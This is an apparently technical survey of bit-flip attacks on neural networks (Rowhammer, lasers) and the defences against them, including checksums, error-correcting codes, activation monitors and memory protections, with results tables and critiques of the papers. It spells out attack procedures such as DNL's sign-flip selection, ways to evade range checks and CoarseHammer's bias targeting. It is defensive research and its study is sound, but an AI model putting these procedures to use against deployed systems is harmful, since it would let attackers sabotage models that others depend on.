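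Limiting a layer's outputs to their normal range works best against exponent flips, because their errors lie far outside that range. Suppose a layer's outputs never exceed 8 on ordinary images. If an exponent flip produces an output of 2.7 × 10^37, the limit cuts it to 8, so the remaining error is at most 8. If a top-bit flip instead changes an 8-bit weight by 0.64 and the weight's input is 5, the output changes by 3.2. An output that should have been 1 becomes 4.2, which is within the limit and passes through unchanged. An attacker can add more flips whose errors stay within the range.

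Rahaman and colleagues compared their own defence with range restriction in a test with 1,000 random flips. They reported 78.5% detection and 74.9% recovery for range restriction, and 82.3% and 76.2% for a related method that limits activations. Their own system detected about 93% of such attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-18. The comparison has little bearing on flips chosen by an attacker. Detection rate is also a poor measure of range restriction, because the method corrects values without having to decide whether an attack took place.

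### Checksums over groups of weights

Li and colleagues designed RADAR to check the weights each time the processor loads them from main memory. It divides a layer into groups of G weights, adds up the stored integers in each group to get a sum M, and derives two bits from it:

S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod 2 gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The processor keeps the correct pair for every group in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot alter. If a newly computed pair differs from the stored one, the group contains an error.

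Flipping one top bit changes M by 128, so it always changes S_B. A group of four weights shows what happens with two flips:

| Top bits flipped | Stored weights | M | S_A | S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 20, 40 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| That of 5 | −123, −3, 20, 40 | −66 | 1 | 1 |
| Those of 5 and 20 | −123, −3, −108, 40 | −194 | 1 | 0 |
| Those of 5 and −3 | −123, 125, 20, 40 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

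Two flips in the same direction leave S_B unchanged, but S_A reveals them. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, and the checksum misses both.

RADAR makes such pairs harder to find by using a secret key to choose which weights the processor negates before adding them up. If it negates the second weight in the example, the intact sum is 5 + 3 + 20 + 40 = 68, which gives the bits 0 and 0. After the last pair of flips, the sum is −123 − 125 + 20 + 40 = −188, which gives 1 and 0, so the check now detects the error. Other pairs now cancel, but an attacker without the key cannot tell which, and any two top-bit flips in a group have a 50% chance of cancelling. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a spacing the attacker does not know, so the attacker cannot tell which weights share a group.

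The checksum shows that a group contains an error but not which weight is wrong, so RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This usually does little harm because most weights are close to zero anyway. Li and colleagues attacked two 8-bit networks with ten PBS flips:

| Network | Group size | Accuracy before | After the attack | After repair | Storage | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
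| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |

With groups of 128, ResNet-18's accuracy recovered to 66.33%. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy recovers to above 69%, but none of their tabulated results with ten flips reaches that level. RADAR detected an average of about 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18. On a simulated processor, it added 0.060 seconds to ResNet-18's running time of 3.268 seconds, while a cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, added 0.317 seconds.

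Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the grouping. This attacker added ten flips in the opposite direction to cancel the original ten in the checksum. RADAR missed many of the flips when neighbouring weights shared a group, but found about as many as in the ordinary attack when the groups mixed distant weights. An attacker who avoided top bits and flipped second bits instead needed about 30 flips to do similar damage to ResNet-20. Adding a third bit to the checksum let RADAR detect these flips as well.

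RADAR still erases a whole group of weights for each flip it detects. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker stops once accuracy has dropped a good deal. An attacker who sees the network recover may instead keep flipping bits, and with groups of 512, RADAR would erase up to 512 weights each time it detected a flip.

### Parity bits hidden in the weights

An error-correcting code can restore damaged bits instead of deleting them. It adds parity bits to the data to form codewords, and the decoder can repair up to a fixed number of errors in each codeword. Parity bits normally take up extra memory, but Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid this by hiding them in the lowest bits of other weights.

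To set up SANAI, the defender flips random bits in one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy the network loses each time. SANAI then protects the most sensitive layers and stores the parity in the low-order bits of the least sensitive ones. Overwriting these bits changes the weights so little that none of the CIFAR networks lost accuracy. A secret key determines how the parity is embedded, so an attacker who has only the weights cannot read it.

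In the PBS tests on ResNets, each codeword covers the top four bits of 24 weights and can survive four errors. Five errors defeat it, so an attacker who can place five flips in one codeword defeats that codeword. PBS did this without trying when neighbouring weights shared a codeword: 500 flips in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 overloaded 22 codewords, with up to 14 errors in one. (Li and colleagues had found PBS flips to be scattered, but they examined only ten per attack.)

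SANAI therefore uses the key to scatter neighbouring weights over different codewords. In Rahaman and colleagues' example of a network with 1,000 codewords, an attacker needs five flips to defeat a codeword if neighbouring weights share it. With the weights scattered, the attacker has to rely on luck, and they estimate that it would take around 400 flips before any codeword fails. This estimate is cautious, since random flips would have only about a 6% chance of causing a failure by 400 flips, and an even chance by about 680.

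The researchers then applied the same 500 PBS flips under both arrangements, with 10% of each network's weights protected:

| Images | Network | Accuracy without attack | Neighbours share codewords | Weights scattered by key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 10.06% | 94.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 35.00% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.1% | 1.16% | 75.48% |
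| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.94% | 75.77% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 0.00% | 1.53% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 1.70% | 81.88% |

Scattering protected five of the six networks. Some entries in the paper are hard to reconcile, though. For the four CIFAR networks, the accuracies are the same to the last digit with shared codewords as with no protection, which would be unlikely if the code had repaired most codewords. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one table lists five codewords with more than four errors but gives the maximum per codeword as two.

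Compact networks were harder to protect. Even with a stronger code that repairs 12 errors, MobileNet-V2 recovered to only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3%, about chance.

The main weakness is that some weights are unprotected. ResNet-18 failed on ImageNet because some of the 500 flips landed in the 90% of its weights that the code does not cover, even though the code repaired every protected codeword. Depending on the network, 76% to 100% of PBS flips fell on protected weights, so up to 120 of the 500 could miss them. An attacker who knows which layers lack protection could confine the search to them. Ordinary PBS needs a median of 13 flips for this design, so such an attack may well succeed on networks that survived the 500 flips in the table.

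With the stronger code, SANAI also cut the success rate of the targeted attack from *T-BFA* on ResNet-50 from about 98% to about 8%, averaged over 132 pairs of ImageNet classes. About 97% of this attack's flips fall in the last layer, which SANAI protects. Here too, the results show how well SANAI repairs the flips an attacker would choose if there were no defence.

Rahaman and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the code, but on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. An attacker who also knew which weights shared a codeword needed about 600 flips to match the damage of 26 ordinary flips. When the weights were scattered among codewords using a key, an attacker without the key did no lasting damage even with 1,300 flips. An attacker with the key could again defeat codewords, but each defeated codeword did less harm.

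SANAI needs no extra memory, but it can protect at most about 48% of a network before it runs out of clean places to store the parity. The researchers' hardware checker adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator chip and 0.63% to its dynamic power. These figures exclude the overhead of correction, because the checker only detects errors and software corrects them.

### Activation monitors and decoy neurons

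BARE-AI looks for the effects of flips instead of checking the weights. Counters on the chip record statistics of each layer's activations, such as how many are close to zero, a number that tends to fall in a damaged network. Beforehand, the defender runs intact and attacked copies of networks and trains a classifier to tell their statistics apart.

When the classifier raises an alarm, BARE-AI selects the layers whose statistics have changed most and examines their weights. For a weight w, it computes

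z = (w − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's original weights. If z is too far from zero, the weight is probably wrong, and BARE-AI replaces it with μ. The defence therefore needs to store only two numbers per layer, not a second copy of the weights.

Rahaman and colleagues detected 95% to 98% of attacks on the exponent bits of 32-bit floating-point weights, 90% to 93% of those on sign bits and 70% to 75% of those on mantissa bits. Undetected mantissa flips usually do little damage.

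How well the repair works also depends on the kind of flip. After 15 flips had reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, BARE-AI restored it to 67.4%. But when an attack flipped the signs of 100 large weights in another ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.3% and recovered only to 46.9%. This may be because flipping a weight's sign doesn't change the size of z when the layer's mean is 0. If the standard deviation is 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.1 goes from z = 5 to z = −5. Any threshold that catches the damaged weight would also have removed the original, along with other large weights that the network needs.

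(A second table in the paper gives a recovery figure of 94.1% for a ResNet-18 with the same accuracy of 29.3% after the attack. This is higher than the 93.1% of the intact network, so it may be a different measure.)

An attacker who knows which statistics BARE-AI records may choose flips that change them as little as possible. In tests, BARE-AI still detected 94.3% of such attacks on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B, a vision transformer. These rates don't measure how much harm the attacks did. Keeping the statistics close to normal may limit an attacker to flips that do less damage.

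False alarms could be a problem in practice. In tests with one to eight random flips, the false alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. The algorithm checks every input, so if this rate applies to each image, an intact network would raise an alarm for roughly one image in 30. The network might then lose some correct weights to the repair.

BARE-AI adds about 10% to the running time, less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area. With only 20 counters, the added running time falls to 6.3% and the detection rate to 93.6%. However, Rahaman and colleagues measured detection in software on a GPU, using three large classifiers together, but calculated the hardware overheads for a much smaller neural network meant to imitate them. It is therefore unclear how well the smaller network detects attacks.

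NeuroPots, which Liu, Yin and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023, adds honeypot neurons as decoys. They look like attractive targets, so the defender can concentrate on a few places where flips are likely. The method is suited to countering a gradient search such as PBS, which targets the steepest gradients it finds, but an attacker who can recognise the decoys could leave them out of the search. Rahaman and colleagues list the method's detection overhead and its difficulty with large models as further limitations, though they do not compare it with BARE-AI on the same attack.

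### Making the search fail

A white-box attacker plans the flips on a copy of the network and expects the victim's network to behave the same way. Some defences are designed to make the victim's network behave differently from the copy.

Aegis (2023) adds small classifiers to the middle layers so that images can exit the network early, at different depths, with an answer. This should help against targeted attacks, many of which change only the last layer, because flips there cannot affect an image that has already exited. But an attacker who knows about the extra classifiers can include all of them in the loss and look for flips near the input, in layers that every image passes through. Rahaman and colleagues list Aegis as still vulnerable to adaptive and targeted attacks, but this is weak evidence because they present no test of it and describe it as selective protection of critical weights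 rather than as a system of early exits.

Obfuscation hides from the attacker where the useful bits are. A computer can scramble the addresses of the weights or store the weights in a secret encoding, so that a flip at a planned position hits a different weight or changes it in an unexpected way. ObfusBFA (2026) adds random dummy operations while the network runs, which are meant to make a carefully chosen flip about as harmless as a random one. That would be a large gain for an 8-bit network, since 100 random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

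Obfuscation is much less promising in a floating-point network. Nearly half of all weights are vulnerable, so an attacker who can hit top exponent bits hardly needs to know which weights they belong to. Rahaman and colleagues also point out that attackers can work out a scrambled memory layout from side channels (indirect signs such as timing), and conclude that randomisation delays an attack without preventing it. RADAR and SANAI also use secrets, but to protect their checks rather than to hide the weights. If a secret leaks, both can still repair an attack that was planned without knowledge of it.

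### Protecting the memory

Many servers and some GPUs have error-correcting memory, which protects all the data stored in it, including the weights. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is 12.5% more storage. Like the A6000's code, it corrects one wrong bit in each block and detects two, but three can go undetected.

Error-correcting memory protects well against most published attacks on weights. PBS spreads its first flips over different layers, and DeepHammer makes at most one planned flip per page, so the memory would repair each flip separately, however many there are in total. To get a wrong weight past the error-correcting code, an attacker needs at least three flips in the same small block. In 2026, Lin and colleagues found only two such blocks on an A6000, which leaves an attacker almost no choice of which weights to corrupt.

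Blocks with two flips are more common, and an attacker can use the resulting uncorrectable errors to shut the network down, even without making it give wrong answers. The page-table attack of Lin and colleagues worked despite error correction, so the safety of the weights also depends on the rest of the system's memory.

In the GPUHammer tests, error correction reduced speed by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Stronger codes need more memory. Rahaman and colleagues explain in *BARE-AI* that a code with codewords of up to 127 bits needs about seven parity bits for each error it repairs. Repairing four errors in 64 bits of data would therefore take about 28 parity bits, or 44% more memory. SANAI avoids this extra memory use by protecting only the most important bits and using space that the weights already occupy.

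Memory can also prevent flips. Recharging the rows more often leaves the attacker less time to disturb a weak cell, but it takes energy and delays ordinary reads, because the memory cannot use a row while recharging it. A more selective method recharges only the neighbours of rows that a program has switched on unusually often.

DNN-Defender, which Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2023, swaps rows that hold important weights with other rows inside the memory chip before the disturbance has built up. Copying a row also restores its charge. After a swap, the attacker has to find the weights again, and the new row may have no weak cell at the required position. Like SANAI, DNN-Defender gives priority to the weights that an attacker would choose first, so its protection depends on how those weights are chosen. It protects only against faults caused by repeated DRAM access, so it would not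 stop a laser attack like that of Dumont and colleagues.

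## 2024 to 2026: sign bits, biases and attacks without data

Most of the defences described so far assume an attacker who uses gradients and test images to pick exact bits in 8-bit weights. From 2024 onwards, researchers developed some attacks that need no images or gradients, and others that don't require the attacker to know the weights or hit one exact bit.

### Ranking exponent bits by weight and gradient

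Progressive bit search (PBS) was designed for integer weights. Levy, Benedek and Sharif adapted its gradient ranking to floating-point weights in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*. The top exponent bit b adds 128b to the exponent. If b is treated as an ordinary number that can vary a little, then

∂w/∂b = 128 × ln 2 × w, so ∂L/∂b ≈ 88.7 × w × ∂L/∂w

The search therefore ranks weights by the absolute value of w × ∂L/∂w. A bit's gradient depends on the size of the weight for floating-point weights, unlike for integer weights. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03 and outranks a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2, which scores 0.02. The search flips a top exponent bit from 0 to 1 only if w × ∂L/∂w is positive, meaning that a larger magnitude would raise the loss, and from 1 to 0 only if the product is negative.

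This slope poorly predicts the size of the damage, since the real flip multiplies the weight by 2^128, but the attack only needs it to identify one harmful flip among many. The basic version runs one forward and backward pass on 128 images, then makes all its flips at once. Further rounds would not help, because the gradients of the other weights drop to zero after the first flips.

Levy and colleagues tested the search in simulation on two networks that classify MNIST digits: a VGG adapted from photographs and a small network with 50,000 weights. The table gives the average relative accuracy drop (RAD) over 15 runs. An RAD of about 0.9 corresponds to chance accuracy.

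| Method | VGG, 1 flip | VGG, 15 flips | VGG, 140 flips | Small network, 1 flip | Small network, 15 flips | Small network, 140 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Testing every top exponent bit | | | | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Ranking by weight × gradient | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Ranking, weights kept in range | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

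One flip chosen by the ranking damaged the small network almost as much as the best flip found by testing every weight. The random flips did surprisingly little damage. Levy and colleagues describe them as flips of the most significant bit. If that means the top exponent bit, the counts of Hong and colleagues suggest that nearly half of the single flips should have done serious harm. The results look more like those of flips at random positions among all 32 bits, so comparing the ranking with them probably exaggerates its benefit.

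The last row shows a version of the attack that evades simple range checks. It can flip any exponent bit, but only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest original weights. This rules out values such as 10^37, so the attack needs around 70 to 140 flips instead of one.

### Sign bits chosen by size and position

The ranking still requires gradients and images. Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), which Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv present in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, needs neither. The final version of their paper appeared in March 2026. The attacker reads the weights, never runs the network, and chooses sign bits as follows:

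1. Consider only the weights in the first ten layers.
2. Sort them by magnitude, largest first.
3. Go down the list and flip the signs, taking at most one weight from each convolutional filter.

Flipping the sign changes a weight w by −2w, so the largest weights change most. Galil and colleagues also justify targeting these weights with an approximation of the loss. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the loss rises by about half the curvature h times the square of the change, or 2hw². If h is similar throughout a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most damage. However, the approximation is meant for small changes, and flipping the sign of one of a layer's largest weights is a big change.

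The limit of one flip per filter prevents flips from cancelling each other. Suppose a filter detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, with weights of 1 and −1, and both pixels are 0.5. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output from 0 to −1, and then flipping the second returns it to 0, the correct value. In MobileNetV3-Large, a third flip in an already damaged filter reduced the RAD from 81% to 47%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%.

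A weight's position in the network can matter more than its size. The largest weights of ShuffleNetV2, a compact network, are in its later layers, and flipping the sign of the largest one lowered accuracy by only 0.13% of its original value. When the attack was limited to the first ten layers, one flip removed 93.9% of the original accuracy. This agrees with the PBS results of Hector and colleagues, in which flips near the input caused most of the damage to convolutional networks.

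A one-pass variant runs the network once on random noise and computes the gradient g of the sum of its outputs. It scores each weight by

S = |w| + |wg + ½w²g²|

Here g² replaces the curvature. A weight of 1 with g = 0.1 scores about 1.1, while a weight of 0.6 with g = 3 scores about 4.0, so the smaller weight ranks first. The variant needs no real images or labels, but the attacker must be able to run the network or a copy of it.

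The researchers tested both variants on 48 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the top-1 accuracy that remained in seven convolutional networks, calculated from the original accuracies and RADs in the paper's full results:

| Network | Before | DNL, 2 flips | DNL, 10 flips | One-pass, 2 flips | One-pass, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 75.1% | 38.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
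| Inception-V3 | 77.3% | 75.8% | 2.5% | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 33.9% | 8.1% | 33.9% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 54.2% | 20.5% | 54.2% | 20.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 49.3% | 6.5% | 56.5% | 27.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 71.2% | 52.9% | 71.2% | 52.9% |

The paper's best-known result, a 99.8% reduction in ResNet-50's accuracy with two flips, comes from the one-pass variant. The paper gives contradictory figures for DNL without that pass. The reduction after eight flips is 99.7% in a comparison with earlier attacks but 40.8% in the full results. That comparison appears twice with nearly identical figures, once for 8-bit networks and once for full-precision ones, so it is weak evidence that DNL beats PBS on quantised networks.

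The general finding is better supported. In the full results, ten flips with either variant removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 42 of the 48 networks (43 according to the text). Size offered no clear protection, although ResNet-152 and a few other large networks were fairly resistant.

Sign flips in a classifier's early layers can also disrupt systems built on it. Mask R-CNN uses ResNet-50 to find and outline objects in photographs. After one sign flip in the ResNet-50 part, Mask R-CNN's average precision for locating objects fell from 0.38 to 0.01.

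### Why most sign flips are harmless

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of 2019. Nearly all the harmful single flips that Hong and colleagues found then were in exponent bits, but they had tested sign bits only in small digit classifiers.

Random sign flips were also mostly harmless in Galil and colleagues' experiments. In many of the 48 networks, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy. Flipping the sign of a typical weight of 0.02 changes it by only 0.04, and the weight is used in only one of many products. DNL does damage by finding the few large weights in early layers whose reversal affects all the later layers.

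A single flip chosen by DNL caused an RAD above 0.1, Hong and colleagues' threshold for a vulnerable weight, in 27 of the 48 networks. The two studies therefore agree that a random flip does the most damage when it hits a top exponent bit. An attacker who can read the weights can also target the few sign bits that are very damaging to flip.

Galil and colleagues claim that sign flips usually do more damage than exponent flips in image networks. They compared ten flips of each kind in 11 networks. Sign flips did more harm in six, including EfficientNet-B0, where they reduced accuracy by 95.8%, compared with 37.4% for exponent flips. Exponent flips did more harm in four, including ResNet-18, where they reduced accuracy by 99.9%, compared with 70.6% for sign flips. In MobileNet-V2, the two did about the same harm.

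If the researchers chose weights by size for both sign and exponent flips, the comparison favours sign bits, because flipping the top exponent bit usually does little harm in weights of 2 or more, or in negative weights before a ReLU. Hong and colleagues found single exponent flips that removed nearly all the accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, so choosing weights better would probably make the exponent attack stronger.

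### Protecting selected sign bits

If only a few sign bits are dangerous, a defender can protect just those. Galil and colleagues propose using DNL's ranking to select them, then storing extra copies or adding an error-correcting code. They tested this against PBS with up to ten flips. The table gives the average RAD:

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
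|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Protecting 1% of the weights worked well for three of the networks, but MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half of its accuracy, contrary to the paper's claim that this level stops the attack on every network tested. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting the highest-ranked weights helped far more than protecting a random 20%.

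An attacker who knows the ranking could skip the protected weights and attack the next most damaging ones. In a floating-point network, the attacker could also flip exponent bits, which this defence does not protect. The tests therefore show mainly that DNL and PBS tend to select the same weights.

DNL also leaves open how the attacker would make the flips. It assumes write access to the stored weights and mentions malicious software with full system privileges as one way to get it. Such an attacker could overwrite the whole network, so using few flips would only help them avoid notice. A Rowhammer attacker would still need memory cells that can flip the chosen sign bits in the right direction, as in DeepHammer.

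### One flip in a 32-bit bias

CoarseHammer, described by Abumandour and colleagues in a November 2026 preprint, targets the 32-bit biases of quantised networks. The attacker does not need to flip an exact bit, and needs no parameter values, gradients or images.

A layer adds each bias to a running total with the same scale s, which is the weight scale multiplied by the input scale. Flipping bit k of a bias, counting from 0, changes its value by 2^k × s.

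Suppose the weight scale is 0.005 and the input scale is 0.05, so s = 0.00025. A bias of 0.5 is stored as the integer 2,000. If the layer's outputs are also 8-bit integers with steps of 0.05, they can represent values from 0 to 12.75, and the software clips anything outside that range. Single flips then have these effects:

| Bit | Flip direction | Change in the bias | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
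| 4 | 1 to 0 | −0.004 | Negligible |
| 12 | 0 to 1 | +1.024 | Moderate shift |
| 16 | 0 to 1 | +16.384 | Most outputs become 12.75 |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | +262.144 | Practically all outputs become 12.75 |
| 31 (sign) | 0 to 1 | −536,871 | All outputs become 0 |

In this example, flipping any of the top 16 bits shifts the bias by more than the output range. The layer adds the bias at every position, so the whole channel gets stuck at one value for every image. For a negative bias the directions reverse, so flips in bits 16 to 30 push the channel to 0 and flipping the sign bit pushes it to the maximum. By comparison, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight with the same scale changes the weight by 0.64, and the effect depends on the input.

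Hong and colleagues found no harmful single flip in their 8-bit LeNet5, which apparently lacked this weakness. They tested only about eight bits per parameter, which suggests that the network stored its biases in 8 bits too.

Abumandour and colleagues compared the effects of bit flips in biases and weights in six quantised convolutional networks by flipping one random bit at a time and recording the change in the class scores. The average squared change for a typical block of biases was 65 to 12,000 times that for a typical block of 8-bit weights. In ResNet18, a random flip in the biases and other high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

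Random flips across the whole network rarely reveal this weakness because the 8-bit weights hold most of the bits. With up to 64 such flips, the median accuracy of five of the six networks hardly changed. The exception was DS-CNN, a small network for recognising spoken words. It keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in 32-bit integers, and random flips reduced it to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs.

### Accepting any bit in the right place

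CoarseHammer prioritizes small blocks of 32-bit numbers, especially those that several operations share, and accepts a flip anywhere inside them. When every attempted flip succeeded, it reduced the six convolutional networks and four language models to chance accuracy in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The median successful run took at most 14 flips for the convolutional networks and at most 24 for the language models.

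The researchers then compared CoarseHammer on simulated memory with PBS, DeepHammer and B3FA, which flips the sign bits of large weights. The sparsest memory had 0.01 flippable bits per million, about one-eleventh of the lowest density in the measurements they cite from 40 DDR4 modules. In that memory, CoarseHammer reduced the most susceptible network to chance accuracy in 84% of runs, while the other three attacks never succeeded.

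PBS and B3FA choose their bits without checking which ones the memory can flip, so most of their planned flips never happened. DeepHammer does check, and at the two lowest densities it made more flips than CoarseHammer, but its flips were in 8-bit weights and did less damage. The gap is partly due to the strict goal of reducing accuracy to chance. When the researchers counted a 10% relative loss of accuracy as success, DeepHammer did better in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory density.

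The simulation also let the attacker put any page of the network in any usable page of memory. To test a less convenient setting, Abumandour and colleagues attacked a desktop computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. The victim's program loaded its network with PyTorch. The attacker could not read the model file, and the operating system varied where the program stored its data. The researchers prepared 16 vulnerable memory pages and influenced which parts of the network landed on them:

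| Network | Accuracy before | Chance accuracy | Average flips in target blocks | Median accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 2.7 | 10.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 11.7 | 9.3% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 9.7 | 21.6% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50% | 3.9 | 52.8% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.6% | 2.8 | 9.9% |

The median attack also reduced all four language models to chance accuracy. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on convolutional networks crashed the program. The sixth convolutional network, DenseNet121, does not appear in these results.

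Small networks were harder to hit because their biases fill only a small part of each page. With four vulnerable pages instead of 16, fewer than half of the attempts on ResNet8 and DS-CNN flipped a bit in a target block.

The attacker still needs to know the architecture, which is easy if the victim uses a public design. Otherwise, the attacker has to infer it from side channels or other clues, which Abumandour and colleagues consider feasible based on earlier research. The preprint is new, so other researchers have had little time to check the results.

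### Fine-tuning and two defences

Some networks keep training after deployment, which changes their weights and can make a planned list of flips outdated. CoarseHammer's targets stay the same because fine-tuning does not change the size or format of the biases. The researchers fine-tuned each convolutional network for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits at the start of each round. Four networks reached chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 did so in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between attacks.

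Using fewer bits per weight did not help either. ResNet8 and ResNet18 with 4-bit or 6-bit weights fell to chance accuracy in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs, because their biases remained 32-bit integers.

Range restriction, which limits each layer's outputs to their normal range, had no effect on the success rate in any of the six convolutional networks. In 91% of the layers it covered, its limits were the same as those that 8-bit inference already imposes. A damaged bias holds its channel's output at one of these limits, which is still a permitted value. Separate limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on each of the other five networks.

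The second defence, DeepDyve, runs a smaller checking model beside the main one. If their answers differ, it runs the main model again. This can correct a brief computing error, but a bit flipped in memory is still flipped on the second run. After the researchers flipped 20 bits in each of the two models, agreement between them fell from 84% to 1%, and the defence flagged more than 96% of inputs without correcting the answers.

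Still, an operator who saw an alarm on nearly every input would know that something was wrong, and reloading an intact copy of the network would remove the damage until the next attack. Protecting the biases may take fewer resources, because they are a small part of the network and checksums or error-correcting codes for them should need little extra memory. Many defences cover only the weights, some because their designers considered biases too small for Rowhammer to hit.

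### Flips in program code

An attacker can also damage the program that runs a network instead of changing the network's parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, introduced FrameFlip, which flips one bit in the code of a library that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine-learning programs use for their calculations. They used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on LeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and each network then did no better than guessing.

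FrameFlip requires no knowledge of the network, because the same faulty code runs whichever network the victim uses. However, the attacker must hit an exact bit in the library. Abumandour and colleagues point out that stray flips nearby could also corrupt instructions that other programs use.

Some developers use a compiler to turn a network into a self-contained program. Its machine code contains the network's structure, such as the loops that move a filter across the image. If a flipped bit makes one of these loops stop after its first step, the program may skip most of a filter's weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues examined 16 such programs in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025) and found an average of 16,599 bits in each, any one of which could ruin the output if flipped.

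The attacker knows the structure of the network but not its weights. The attacker trains several networks with the same structure on random noise with arbitrary labels, compiles them, and looks for single bit flips that ruin all of them. About 70% of the bits found this way also worked on the victim's program, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen bits. On DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced the victim's accuracy to the level of random guessing, and 71.1% of the successful attacks needed only one flip.

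Quantisation gave little protection here, since the attack does not depend on how far a flip can move a weight. The compiled 8-bit ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 had 15,846 vulnerable bits in its code, while the full-precision version had 8,091. The quantised program was more than twice as long, so its share of vulnerable bits was slightly lower (2.17% compared with 2.59%).

The same researchers presented BitShield, a defence for compiled networks, at the same conference in 2025. Abumandour and colleagues note that it does not cover the many networks that run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, so it would not stop FrameFlip there.
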